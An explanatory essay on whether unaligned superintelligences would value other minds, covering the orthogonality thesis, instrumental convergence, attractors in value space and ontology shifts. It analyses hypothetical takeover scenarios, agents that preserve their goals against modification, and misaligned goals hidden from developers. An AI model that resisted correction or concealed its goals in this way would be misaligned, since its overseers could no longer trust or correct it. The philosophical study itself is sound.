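# Whether superintelligent agents with arbitrary goals would value other minds

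## The question and its terms

An artificial intelligence much more capable than any person might come to pursue goals that nobody chose for it. People who work on AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, have long disagreed about how such a system would treat other beings with goals of their own, whether humans, animals, aliens or other machines. One view is that it would value other minds only for their usefulness. The other is that advanced agents tend to converge on one of a few sets of values, whatever goals they started with, and that some of these sets may include concern for other minds. The dispute draws on moral philosophy, game theory and evolutionary biology as much as on computer science.

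The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. Olle Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) recounts the standard scenario, in which the agent becomes superintelligent and turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. It uses people because their bodies contain usable matter, not out of malice. The example goes back to about 2003, and the encyclopedia entry *Paperclip maximizer* traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has since explained that he had in mind a failure in which people give the AI some other goal, and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans. Many readers had instead taken the example for a story about a careless instruction to make paperclips. Yudkowsky's version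 fits the present question better, because nobody in it chose the goal.

Suppose one superintelligent agent wants only paperclips, while another also gives a little weight to what other minds want. The second would turn nearly everything within reach into paperclips but leave the inhabitants of a planet or two to run their own affairs. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a human counterpart to the second agent, a law-abiding sect whose members spend their money on paperclips, stack the boxes in their backyards and leave their neighbours alone. The question is which of the two agents is more typical of superintelligences that nobody aligned. Because this is a question about frequency, it can't be answered by proving that one of them could exist or by arguing that engineers would be prudent to plan for one of them.

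### Basic terms

The usual definition of superintelligence, which Häggström quotes from Bostrom, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A system would meet this definition if it outdid the best physicists, negotiators and programmers at their own work, and most other people at theirs, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beat every human.

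An optimisation process is any system that steers the world towards some outcomes over others, such as a person, a firm or an AI. Biological evolution counts too, although, as *Draft: Introduction to optimization* points out, it has no target written down anywhere. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on the steering. List all N outcomes that could have occurred, rank them by the preferences of the process, and count the n outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that did occur. The optimisation power is then

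log₂(N / n) bits.

A process that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits of optimization power. This measure doesn't depend on whether the outcome is worth wanting, so a process that makes paperclips and one that cures diseases can score the same.

A ranking of outcomes is a preference ordering. A utility function goes further and assigns each outcome a number, so that an agent can also compare gambles: it takes the action with the highest expected number. For the paperclip maximiser the number is the count of paperclips, P. One can write the utility function of the milder agent as

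U = (1 − w) · P + w · S,

where S stands for how far other minds get what they want and w for the weight the agent gives to that. Setting w to zero gives back the paperclip maximiser, and a negative w describes spite, a wish that others should not get what they want. The size of w means something only once P and S share a common scale, which is why some writers prefer to ask what share of its resources an agent would spend on helping others. The whole apparatus is also an idealisation. Häggström leaves it open whether human beings have final goals at all.

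A final value, often called a "terminal value", is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something it wants because it helps the agent get something else. Yudkowsky's example of an instrumental value is a Toyota Corolla, which engineers have heavily optimised but hardly anyone values much apart from the trips it makes possible.

Value space is the set of all final goals an agent could have, together with some measure of how similar two goals are. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) illustrates the idea with a wider space, that of all possible minds. In that space all humans form one small, tight cluster, and even people who seem as different as the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. Agents that want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi without end, are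 far outside the cluster. Similarity between goals is harder to measure than the spatial metaphor suggests. For example, "maximise pleasure" and "maximise the pleasure of the people now alive" differ by a few words but lead to very different futures.

### Three ways of valuing another mind

An agent can value another optimisation process as a means to an end, as an object it likes to have around, or as something whose goals it wants to see achieved. People could value a tiger in a zoo in any of these ways.

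An owner who values a tiger for the tickets it sells will feed it well while visitors come and replace it when a cheaper attraction draws the same crowd. Farmers have treated chickens in a similar way, breeding them to lay faster and grow more meat. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that some modern birds have breasts so large that they cannot walk. Pressure for better treatment came from people who cared about the chickens themselves, since a wish for cheap eggs would never have produced it.

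Suppose instead that the owner enjoys having a tiger. The owner would then keep it even if it lost money, but what the owner likes is an idea of what a tiger should be. The owner might still breed tigers for a paler coat and a duller temper, or keep one behind glass for life. On the same website, *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* imagines an AI that is fond of humans in this way and makes a new breed of them without loneliness, or without music. In the comments under Nate Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses cows to distinguish this kind of fondness from caring about what an animal wants. If people cared only about the look of cows, he writes, "highly optimized cow-shaped objects" would serve them better than cows do. Christiano thinks people also care, a little, about actual cows getting what the cows want.

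An owner with that attitude would have to find out what the tiger wants, and would probably give it a large forest with little or no fencing and no visitors. Carlsmith describes the attitude as giving intrinsic weight to the values of others. On this view, if a creature does not want to die, that is in itself a reason not to kill it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

A person can like something without caring about it, or the reverse. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving*, an essay on what it calls cosmopolitan agents, gives the example of a crystal on a desk, which its owner likes but does not think should have any say in the world. The opposite case is an extremely annoying person whom nobody wants to be around but who still deserves to steer their own life. One commenter under Soares's essay cares how existing chickens fare, and would spend a large part of their own resources to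 end factory farming, but would not mind a future with no chickens.

Even an agent with a benevolent-sounding goal may lack the third attitude. Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian who wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible and has the power to bring it about. Human bodies are an inefficient way to turn matter into pleasure, so this agent has the same reason as the paperclip maximiser to take them apart. It would fill the universe with something nicer than paperclips, but the people in the way would have no more say in the matter.

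An agent's behaviour is a weak guide to which attitude it has. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* describes a "despotic" agent that is unsure whether it will win a contest for power, so it agrees with its rivals that the winner will provide something for the losers. It then wins and keeps the agreement. The agent made the agreement as insurance against losing, though an onlooker would see generosity, and it owes nothing to minds that never had a chance of winning. In the formula above, w covers only the wish that others get what they want. Ticket sales, fondness and insurance belong to the agent's other goals.

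### The two pictures

In the first picture, most of the superintelligences that would come into being if nobody aligned them have a w close to zero. Some are slightly kind and some slightly spiteful, and the average is close to zero. The average alone doesn't define this picture, because a population split evenly between agents that are very kind to other minds and agents that are very spiteful would also average zero.

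This picture is appealing partly because it is symmetrical. Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted by a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, holds that for every mind that thinks some value follows from a moral argument, there is "an equal and opposite mind" that thinks the contrary follows. Another commenter, on Soares's essay, applies this idea to small weights, arguing that if an AI might give a trillionth of its weight to concern for weaker beings, it might equally give a trillionth to pleasure in its enemies' suffering. But a symmetry among possible minds extends to actual minds only if the process that produces them is equally likely to produce either kind.

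In the second picture, the final goals of most superintelligences fall into a few clusters, and the rest of value space is nearly empty. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* discusses the strongest version, that "all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals", but the picture does not require a claim this strong.

The two pictures are compatible, though people often treat them as rivals. The first describes a single quantity, and the second describes the shape of the whole distribution. If nearly all superintelligences came to want power for its own sake and cared for nobody, both pictures would be true, because the goals would form one tight cluster with w at zero. Both would be false if superintelligences had wildly different goals but nearly all happened to share a small concern for weaker minds. Evidence that goals cluster is therefore not evidence of kindness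 unless we also know where the clusters are.

A single w also doesn't specify whose wants count. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who share a world with two chickens. Alice gives a human ten times the weight of a chicken, while Bob gives all four creatures equal weight. If Alice controlled the universe, each human would receive 10/22 of it to use as they pleased, and each chicken would receive 1/22. If Bob controlled it, each of the four would receive a quarter. Both value other minds, yet each finds the other's division badly wrong. A cluster of caring agents could disagree in the same way about humans, and some might give them as little weight as Alice gives chickens.

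### Attractors and basins

An attractor is a region of value space that many agents reach from different starting goals. Writers use the word for three different things.

It can mean a region where the process that creates minds tends to put them. Bostrom remarks that nobody should be very surprised if an alien cared about food, injury and offspring, since evolution tends to produce creatures that do. Commercial AI development may also favour certain kinds of minds, because firms build systems that they know how to build and that customers will pay for. Agents in such a cluster start out there, so none has to change its goals for the cluster to form.

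"Attractor" can also mean a conclusion that an agent reaches by examining and revising its own values. In this sense an individual agent's values do change, as when a person who grew up eating meat thinks about it and stops. If minds with different starting values kept arriving at the same conclusion, that conclusion would be an attractor in this sense.

Finally, it can mean a set of goals that survives competition. Agents that put most of their resources into growth may outlast agents that use them for other things, until the survivors resemble one another. The mix of goals in the population can shift this way even if no individual's goals change.

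An argument for one kind of attractor lends little support to the others, and the three could lead to different values. For example, firms might build obliging assistants, those assistants might reflect and adopt an austere moral theory, and competition might then eliminate the ones that acted on it.

How much an attractor matters depends on its basin of attraction, the set of starting goals that lead to it. *The ground of optimization* (2020) illustrates basins with a ball in a valley. A ball released anywhere inside the valley rolls to the bottom, even if it is pushed on the way down, but a ball released beyond the rim rolls somewhere else. The essay's other main example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly stepping downhill on the function (x² − 2)². From a first guess of 1 it arrives at 1.414, even if someone overwrites the running estimate with 1.2 or 3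 halfway through. The function also has a second valley, which the essay does not mention. From exactly 0, the boundary between the two basins, the program does not move, and from a first guess of −1 it arrives at −1.414, although it has applied the same rule without error.

For values, write B(a) for the set of starting goals from which an agent ends up at the attractor a. The share of agents that end up at a is then

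μ(B(a)),

where μ is the probability that a newly made agent starts somewhere in that set. A basin can take up most of value space and catch almost nobody, if the process that creates minds rarely starts them inside it. A narrow basin can be enough if developers know how to aim for it. *Niceness is unnatural*, an otherwise pessimistic essay, mentions as a stroke of luck that large parts of human values might have "pretty-wide basins that we can get the AI into if we're trying".

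Not every goal-directed system has such a wide basin. *The ground of optimization* describes a robot whose instructions specify where to put a vase. If a few bits in its memory are altered, the robot carries the vase to a new place just as steadily, and nothing restores the original instruction. If advanced AIs hold their final goals in a similar way, a change to an AI's goal would also persist, whatever the new goal was.

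### End points in goal space

Häggström puts these possibilities on one scale, an idea he credits to Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher who has written in defence of orthogonality. Häggström treats an AI's final goal as a point that can move through the space of goals, and asks how many places there are where it can stop.

The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, suggests that most goals are possible end points for an agent. Häggström's reason is that an agent can judge a proposed new goal only by the goal it already holds. A paperclip maximiser that considers taking up the preservation of ecosystems asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is usually its current one. The exceptions he allows come mostly from other agents. In his example, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets unless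 the maximiser rewrites its own goal, and offers a protected heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it complies. The maximiser gives up its goal because it calculates that doing so will result in more paperclips.

What Häggström calls the Moral Realism Tall Order is at the other end of the scale. It combines three contested claims in moral philosophy: that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that any such agent who knows it will act on it. If all three hold, every superintelligence would end up with the same goal. Häggström doubts that they do, but he admits that his case for stable goals partly assumes that they do not. The shared goal would not have to be friendly. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, every superintelligence would adopt the goal of Carlsmith's utilitarian, with the same consequences for human bodies.

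Some cases fall between the extremes and have a handful of end points. This could happen if a true morality leaves some choices open and agents settle them by different rules. Designers would then have less freedom than under orthogonality but more than under the Tall Order, and the main task of alignment would be to find out which end points are good and start the AI inside the basin of one of them. Häggström also mentions paths that never settle and so have no end points.

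His scale counts the goals that superintelligent agents could end up with, but not how many agents would end up with each. Even if they could settle on nearly any goal, nine in ten could still settle on similar ones if their makers or rivals pushed them toward those goals.

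## What the orthogonality thesis does and does not claim

The orthogonality thesis is the usual reason for thinking that a superintelligence might not care about people at all. Bostrom named the thesis, and later authors have defended narrower and stronger versions of it. All of them are about which combinations of intelligence and final goals can exist. People often cite them as if they showed which combinations to expect, but that claim needs different evidence.

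### Bostrom's statement

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He imagines a graph with intelligence and final goals on axes at right angles, which is what "orthogonal" means in geometry. Each point on the graph stands for a logically possible agent. The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal".

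The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal or the processing power to act on one. An intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long. "In principle" is a larger qualification. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice even for people who knew how to build it.

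The orthogonality thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence, which covers skills such as planning. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be an excellent planner. He argues similarly that even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them that way.

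Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on Yudkowsky's version of the claim, responds to the objection that this wins the argument by definition. It argues that the label "intelligent" makes no practical difference, because an agent that can enclose a star in solar collectors is equally powerful whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

Bostrom finds some support in David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate action without a desire, but he doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate alone, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

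### Armstrong's three steps

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong admits that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, for example because it would need twenty years to check what its goal is. He also does not address how goals change as an agent becomes more intelligent. He claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

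Armstrong begins with idealised agents such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that maximises whatever reward signal its designer gives it. If the designer ties the reward to some measurable goal G, the result is an extremely capable agent working towards G. Nobody could build AIXI, so he imagines such an agent trying to design the best possible pursuer of G that would fit in our universe. Someone who thinks no efficient agent could have goal G must believe that this agent would fail, and that a human society would also fail even if it had a million years and every reason to succeed.

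Armstrong then considers human-level AI. People have wanted an enormous variety of things, and he thinks anyone able to build a human-level AI could give it any goal some human has had. To extend the range further, he points out that a person with a gun to their head will do almost anything. A programmer could recreate this situation in one system by combining a simple "gunman" that measures progress towards G with a capable agent that wants to survive. He also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate someone else's plans, even after that person has died.

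For superintelligence, his main argument uses an oracle, an AI that gives accurate answers to questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each available action would lead to and take the one that best serves G. Together, the two would act as a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who denies orthogonality for superintelligence would therefore have to say that nobody can build an oracle.

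All three steps have weak points. Arbital notes that a computable relative of AIXI can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that making the same design care about diamonds in the outside world would be hard. AIXI therefore shows that a powerful agent can want any kind of reward signal, which is narrower than any kind of goal. In the gunman system, the capable part wants to live and serves G only while the threat lasts, although Armstrong expects a humanlike agent would eventually adopt G as its own goal.

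The oracle argument requires a planner that will serve any goal connected to it. *orthogonality is expensive* calls this orthogonality at runtime, meaning that a single AI can switch between arbitrary goals as it runs. Most people instead mean orthogonality in design, which is the possibility of building an AI for any goal. A system with one fixed goal can learn habits that suit its tasks and ignore whatever doesn't affect its reward, but a general-purpose planner has to search for a solution each time. The essay therefore treats complete generality as one end of a trade-off with efficiency. Oracles may still be possible, but an agent that depends on one could be slower than an agent whose whole mind has developed around its goal.

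Armstrong's most persuasive argument is against the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Designers who wanted a different goal and saw this convergence coming would do all they could to prevent it, and the claim requires every one of them to fail. He admits that he has less to say against the weaker claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach. His argument also concerns what determined designers could achieve, so it has little bearing on which goals designers will actually aim for or produce by accident.

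### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

The weak form of Yudkowsky's thesis is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. This requires only one possible design for each goal, so the thesis can be true even if many designs, such as those related to AIXI, can't hold a given goal.

The strong form of the thesis is that an agent with a given goal faces no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. Arbital supports this with a thought experiment in which aliens pay humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble planning how to make paperclips. They would build factories, do research and keep themselves fed. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way. The strong form doesn't require that an agent be able to achieve goals that people couldn't achieve even for pay, such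 as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

The strong form could be false. A paperclip maximiser might keep its goal only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and the same defect might make it worse at physics. Or it might be unusually hard for an agent to design a successor that still wanted paperclips. Arbital counts either discovery as a refutation, since the only difficulty the strong form allows for is finding actions that achieve the goal.

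In the comments on the Arbital page, Christiano objects to Yudkowsky's confidence of about 99 per cent in the thesis. He accepts that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, but says we can infer little from this about efficiency. He suggests that powerful systems might be able to pursue only goals about their own sense data, or that an agent might have to work constantly to stop processes inside it from spreading for their own benefit, which agents that aim only to expand would not need to do. Yudkowsky suggests counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95 per cent as efficient in its thinking as any other agent. Christiano would require the gap to shrink to nothing as systems become more sophisticated.

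He also estimates the effect of a small gap. If two projects race to take over the world, and their productivity typically varies by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to their goals, a project with a 5 per cent handicap would still win about 48 per cent of the time. Christiano considers such a loss regrettable but far from catastrophic. He expects that if orthogonality fails, it is more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, which would count against the hope that intelligence brings kindness.

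### From possible to probable

None of the three versions of orthogonality gives the probability of any goal. A word processor offers a comparison. It can save any string of a million characters, and almost all such strings are gibberish, but the files people save are mostly letters, reports and essays. Even a complete account of what the program can store would not help predict what is on a particular computer.

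The usual argument from orthogonality to hostile AI runs together three claims. Write i for a level of intelligence and g for a final goal:

- Possibility: for nearly every pair of i and g, an agent with both could exist.
- Independence: P(g | i) = P(g), so knowing how intelligent an agent is doesn't help anyone guess its goal.
- Spread: P(g) is thin everywhere, with no region of value space holding much of the probability.

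Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky argue that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. To conclude that a superintelligence will almost certainly want something useless to people, one needs something close to a different claim, that superintelligences' goals will be spread widely across the possibilities. This doesn't follow even if goals are statistically independent of intelligence. If every company trained obedient assistants at every level of intelligence, and the training always worked, goals would be independent of intelligence and also nearly identical. The thesis's name makes these claims easier to confuse, because statisticians call uncorrelated variables "orthogonal". Armstrong also offers a weaker formula, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. A reader could take this to mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals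 are impossible, or that all are about equally likely.

The strong form alone doesn't determine how likely each goal is. If a goal adds no difficulty of its own, a program for an intelligent agent should be about as long as the part that does the thinking plus the part that describes the goal. If programs were then drawn at random, with each extra bit halving a program's chance of being drawn, a goal that took ten more bits to describe would be about a thousand times rarer, and simple goals would dominate. Bostrom says something similar when he calls a superintelligence that only calculates digits of pi "probably technically easier" to build than one with humane values. But engineers select training data, test the results and discard systems that behave badly, so the length of a goal's description is only one influence on whether a system ends up with that goal.

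Bostrom lists ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. If its designers are competent, we can predict its goals from what they intended. If it began as a detailed copy of a human brain, it may have kept that person's motives, although copying and later enhancement could corrupt them. Both predictions are compatible with orthogonality. Most developers would like their systems to get along with people, so most systems will if such systems aren't much harder to build than others. If they are much harder to build, the developers' wishes will have less effect on the outcome, and orthogonality doesn't settle how hard they are to build.

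A case for AI risk therefore needs further premises. The usual second premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers this claim together with the orthogonality thesis and concludes only that, if agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, people shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that a given agent won't. This is a reason for testing and caution, but it doesn't settle whether catastrophe is likely.

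Getting from the orthogonality thesis to a probable catastrophe requires reasons to think that real development will produce dangerous goals, and that developers will fail to notice or correct them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that misaligned goals may be hard to detect, partly because an agent with such goals would have reason to hide them. It is more sceptical that they will arise. The known cases of trained systems pursuing the wrong goal in a new setting are mild compared with what a catastrophe would require, and many involve very simple systems. In one, an agent collects keys and ignores the chests, and any current language model can explain why that is a mistake.

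Being able to explain a mistake is different from wanting to avoid it. A superintelligence might understand exactly what its makers meant and have no wish to do it. The orthogonality thesis therefore implies that we can't infer that a system cares about its makers' intentions just because it understands them. It doesn't show that training produces systems that understand without caring, which people have to find out by studying training.

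### The rival theses

Five positions cover most of the dispute. The table starts with the loosest connection between intelligence and goals and ends with the tightest.

| Position | Claim |
|---|---|
| Strong orthogonality | An agent with a given goal faces no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal |
| Weak orthogonality | Arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal |
| Obliqueness | Goals change as intelligence grows but don't all converge, and no clean line separates them from beliefs |
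| Diagonality | Final goals converge as intelligence grows |
| Universal moral motivation | Advanced minds discover what is right, and anyone who understands what is right wants to do it |

The image of a diagonal comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that advanced systems end up valuing only intelligence and power themselves, losing every other value on the way. The general diagonality thesis doesn't specify the end point. Its main difficulty is that the standard theory of rational choice describes how an agent can pursue its preferences consistently, but not what those preferences should be. A consistent paperclip maximiser and a consistent staple maximiser satisfy the theory equally well. Defenders of diagonality therefore usually appeal to something outside the individual mind, above all competition.

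Arbital calls universal moral motivation "universalist moral internalism". The name can mislead, because philosophers usually use "internalism" for the view that someone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. That view is compatible with orthogonality, since a paperclip maximiser may never make such judgements. The universal claim is related to what Häggström calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, and whether it is true depends on questions about moral truth and reflection.

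*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis on biological grounds. It objects to the paperclip scenario because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In animals, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to doubt that minds consist of an all-purpose reasoner with a detachable goal, but a weaker reason to doubt that a paperclip maximiser is possible. Such an agent might learn many facts about wire and steel because they matter for making paperclips, and its intelligence would then be shaped by its values as much as an animal's is.

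### The case for obliqueness

Supporters of obliqueness argue that real minds don't divide into one part that holds beliefs and another that holds values. They reject the simple picture of an agent, in which beliefs improve with intelligence while values stay the same.

One reason comes from the formal theory of choice, in which a change in an agent's beliefs can be offset by a change in its values, leaving its choices the same. Suppose an agent must choose a site for a paperclip factory. A site in the valley would yield 10 million paperclips in a dry year and none in a flood, while a site on the hill would yield 6 million either way. An agent that thinks floods and dry years equally likely expects 5 million paperclips from the valley and 6 million from the hill, so it builds on the hill. A second agent thinks a flood is twice as likely as a dry year, but values a paperclip in a flooded world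 half as much as one in a dry world. Its totals are about 3.3 million for the valley and 4 million for the hill, which are in the same ratio, so it also builds on the hill. For any agent that maximizes expected utility, multiplying the probability of some set of worlds by any positive factor, dividing the utility in those worlds by the same factor, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one leaves its choices unchanged.

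An agent's choices therefore don't determine where its beliefs end and its values begin. The argument is that beliefs change with intelligence, so it would be surprising if values stayed entirely fixed when only an arbitrary line separates them from beliefs. But the ambiguity is a problem for an observer who sees only the agent's choices. An engineer who had written a separate utility function into the program would know what it contained. The example also works only if a paperclip can be worth less in a flood. If the agent values only the number of paperclips, nobody can redraw the line this way. The formal result shows that the boundary between beliefs and values is partly conventional, but not that the goal changes as the agent becomes more intelligent.

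A second reason is that limited minds can hold only some values. An animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to care about its standing in a group, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't value an elegant proof. Greater intelligence also makes inconsistent values harder to keep. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit and three pennies fewer. A more intelligent agent would be more likely to notice the problem and change its preferences.

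Bostrom allows for part of this by exempting goals too complex for an unintelligent mind to hold. He also doubts that intelligent agents will always remove their inconsistencies. An agent that never expects to meet anyone who would exploit them, or that refuses to gamble, has little to gain from removing them. Consistency alone also excludes few goals, since a paperclip maximiser can easily be consistent.

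Mathematical reasoning offers a better example of an oblique change. Logical induction is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Many small programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets it can. Some statements can never be proved or refuted, so two versions of the algorithm may disagree about them forever, yet each version keeps adjusting its estimates of those statements to fit its other estimates. If some of the estimates were about how good various outcomes are, they would shift as the agent thought longer, but different agents wouldn't all arrive at the same answer. It is also hard to tell beforehand which statements can't be settled, so a designer can't simply separate them from the rest and treat them as the agent's values. A designer could still use the algorithm only for factual questions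 and attach a fixed goal, but it is an open question whether an efficient mind could keep to that arrangement.

The last reason is that parts of a mind can acquire goals of their own. An AI that solves problems by searching through huge numbers of programs may find one that pursues its own goal. If that program is good at getting selected, it can gain influence over the whole system, which then stops serving the goal its designers wrote down. Christiano has a similar worry about internal processes that spread for their own benefit.

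Here the agent has a strong reason to resist, since, as Häggström argues, it judges any new goal by its present one. Bostrom considers keeping one's final goals useful for nearly any end, and in an example from Arbital, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. A sufficiently capable agent would likewise try to design itself so that no internal process could take over. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goal to win a partner's trust, or deletes part of a goal because storing it would use more resources than it is likely to be worth. Protecting a goal may also take many resources. If it takes many for some goals and few for others, the strong form of orthogonality is false, but the weak form can still be true.

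### A goal stated in a false physics

The most troublesome argument for obliqueness concerns ontology shifts. An agent's ontology is the set of basic things it uses to describe the world, and its goal has to refer to some of them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what its goal now refers to.

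Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a simpler case, an agent that wants to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers gave this agent a physics in which atoms have no parts and carbon is one of the basic kinds. The agent then discovers that atoms have nuclei, and that what it called a carbon atom contains six protons and usually six neutrons. About one in a hundred has seven neutrons, and a very few have eight.

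The agent might look through its new list of basic things for "carbon atom", find nothing, and conclude that no possible future contains diamond. It would then have no reason to prefer one action to another. Or it might count only atoms with six protons and six neutrons. About one per cent of the carbon in its existing diamonds would then no longer count, and it would have a reason to take them apart and replace the heavier atoms. The sensible choice, which a human chemist would make at once, is to count every atom with six protons, because the number of protons determines how an atom forms bonds, and the goal was about bonds.

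Even the sensible choice leaves undecided whether to count an atom that will stop being carbon. Carbon with eight neutrons decays into nitrogen, half of it within about 5,700 years. In the old physics no carbon atom ever became anything else, so the goal contained no rule for this case, and an agent that cares about the distant future has to add one.

de Blanc looked for a general method of translation. Let U be a utility function over the states of the old model, and let φ be a function that maps each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, with probabilities. The agent can then judge a new state s by

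U(φ(s)),

taking the average if φ gives several old states. He chose φ, along with a second function running the other way, so that each model would predict the other's behaviour and observations as closely as possible.

His test case was an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer search, run ten times from random starting points, found several candidate translations. The best one matched the new ends to the old ends, the second and fourth new squares to the two old inner squares, and the new middle square to either inner square with almost equal probability (0.503 and 0.496). The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other square had 0, so the agent kept its goal.

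The result is different if the agent originally wanted to stand in the second square from the left. Under the same translation, the new second square is worth 1 and the middle square is worth 0.503. Without making any error in reasoning, an agent that used to want exactly one place now also wants, about half as much, a place it didn't know existed.

de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. A more basic problem is that the result depends on how one measures the closeness of two models. He uses a standard measure from information theory, but another might give another translation, and the evidence that led the agent to its new physics doesn't show which measure to use. Choosing one is therefore rather like having a preference.

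Defenders of orthogonality can accept this and say that the preference is part of the agent's goal, which the agent reinterprets as faithfully as it can. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might change how it represents a goal to carry it over to a new ontology. An agent that expected to revise its theory of physics could also choose a translation rule in advance. This reply is reasonable and seems sufficient in easy cases like carbon. In harder cases, it depends on some standard of faithfulness, and two agents that began with the same goal could use different standards and end up wanting different things.

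The weak form needs only a small amendment in response to these arguments. If a goal can be stated in terms that match the real world, the arguments don't rule out a very intelligent agent having it. Goals that depend on a mistake are the exception. An agent that wanted to maximise phlogiston, the substance that early chemists believed burning things release, would have to reinterpret its goal or give it up.

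The same problem arises for an agent that cares about others. In the formula for the milder agent, S stands for how far other minds get what they want, and "mind" and "want" also belong to an ontology. An agent that came to understand brains in much finer detail would have to decide which physical processes count as wanting something, and whether two identical copies of a person count once or twice. Unless it could translate its goal well, its concern for other minds could become as distorted as a goal about diamond.

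### Room for attractors

Weak orthogonality rules out almost no pattern of attractors, only the claim that no agent of any design could escape a given attractor. Arbital uses a separate term, "pragmatic inevitability", for the claim that almost every feasible way of building AI leads to an agent that acts as if it pursued one particular goal. Yudkowsky thinks this claim is false, but showing that requires evidence about methods of building AI. Diagonality is also compatible with weak orthogonality if it means only that goals tend to converge.

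Strong orthogonality holds that no goal makes an agent worse at thinking. This rules out one reason agents might converge on certain goals, which is that all other goals would impair their thinking. They could still converge because of their makers' choices or competition.

If diagonality held without exception, all agents would end up with the same values, whatever values they started with. In Land's version, w would then be zero, because an agent that wants only intelligence and power gives other minds no weight of their own. Universal moral motivation would lead to the same end point as Häggström's Tall Order.

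If obliqueness is true, agents' values might settle at one of several attractors, converge only partly and leave many goals open, or keep changing indefinitely. The arguments for it give no reason to expect the changes to favour other minds, since an extra square in a corridor can alter a kind goal as easily as a selfish one. An agent's starting goal would still affect where it ended up, so its makers would have some influence, but to use it well they would have to predict how the goal would change as the agent learned more.

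## Values centred near zero

The argument that superintelligences would be indifferent to other minds often rests on an intuition that the space of possible values is enormous and concern for other minds is a small part of it. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. If nobody aligns a superintelligence, its final goals are in effect a random draw from value space.
2. The draw doesn't favour caring about other minds over opposing them. A goal that gives them weight w is as likely as one that gives them −w.
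3. So the average weight is zero.
4. Other minds are only one of a huge number of things that a goal could be about, so nearly every weight is tiny.
5. So nearly every unaligned superintelligence would treat other minds according to their usefulness.

Step 3 follows from step 2 because a matching negative weight cancels each positive one. Step 4, the claim that most weights are tiny, follows from neither step and needs separate support, because symmetry determines the centre of the distribution but not its width.

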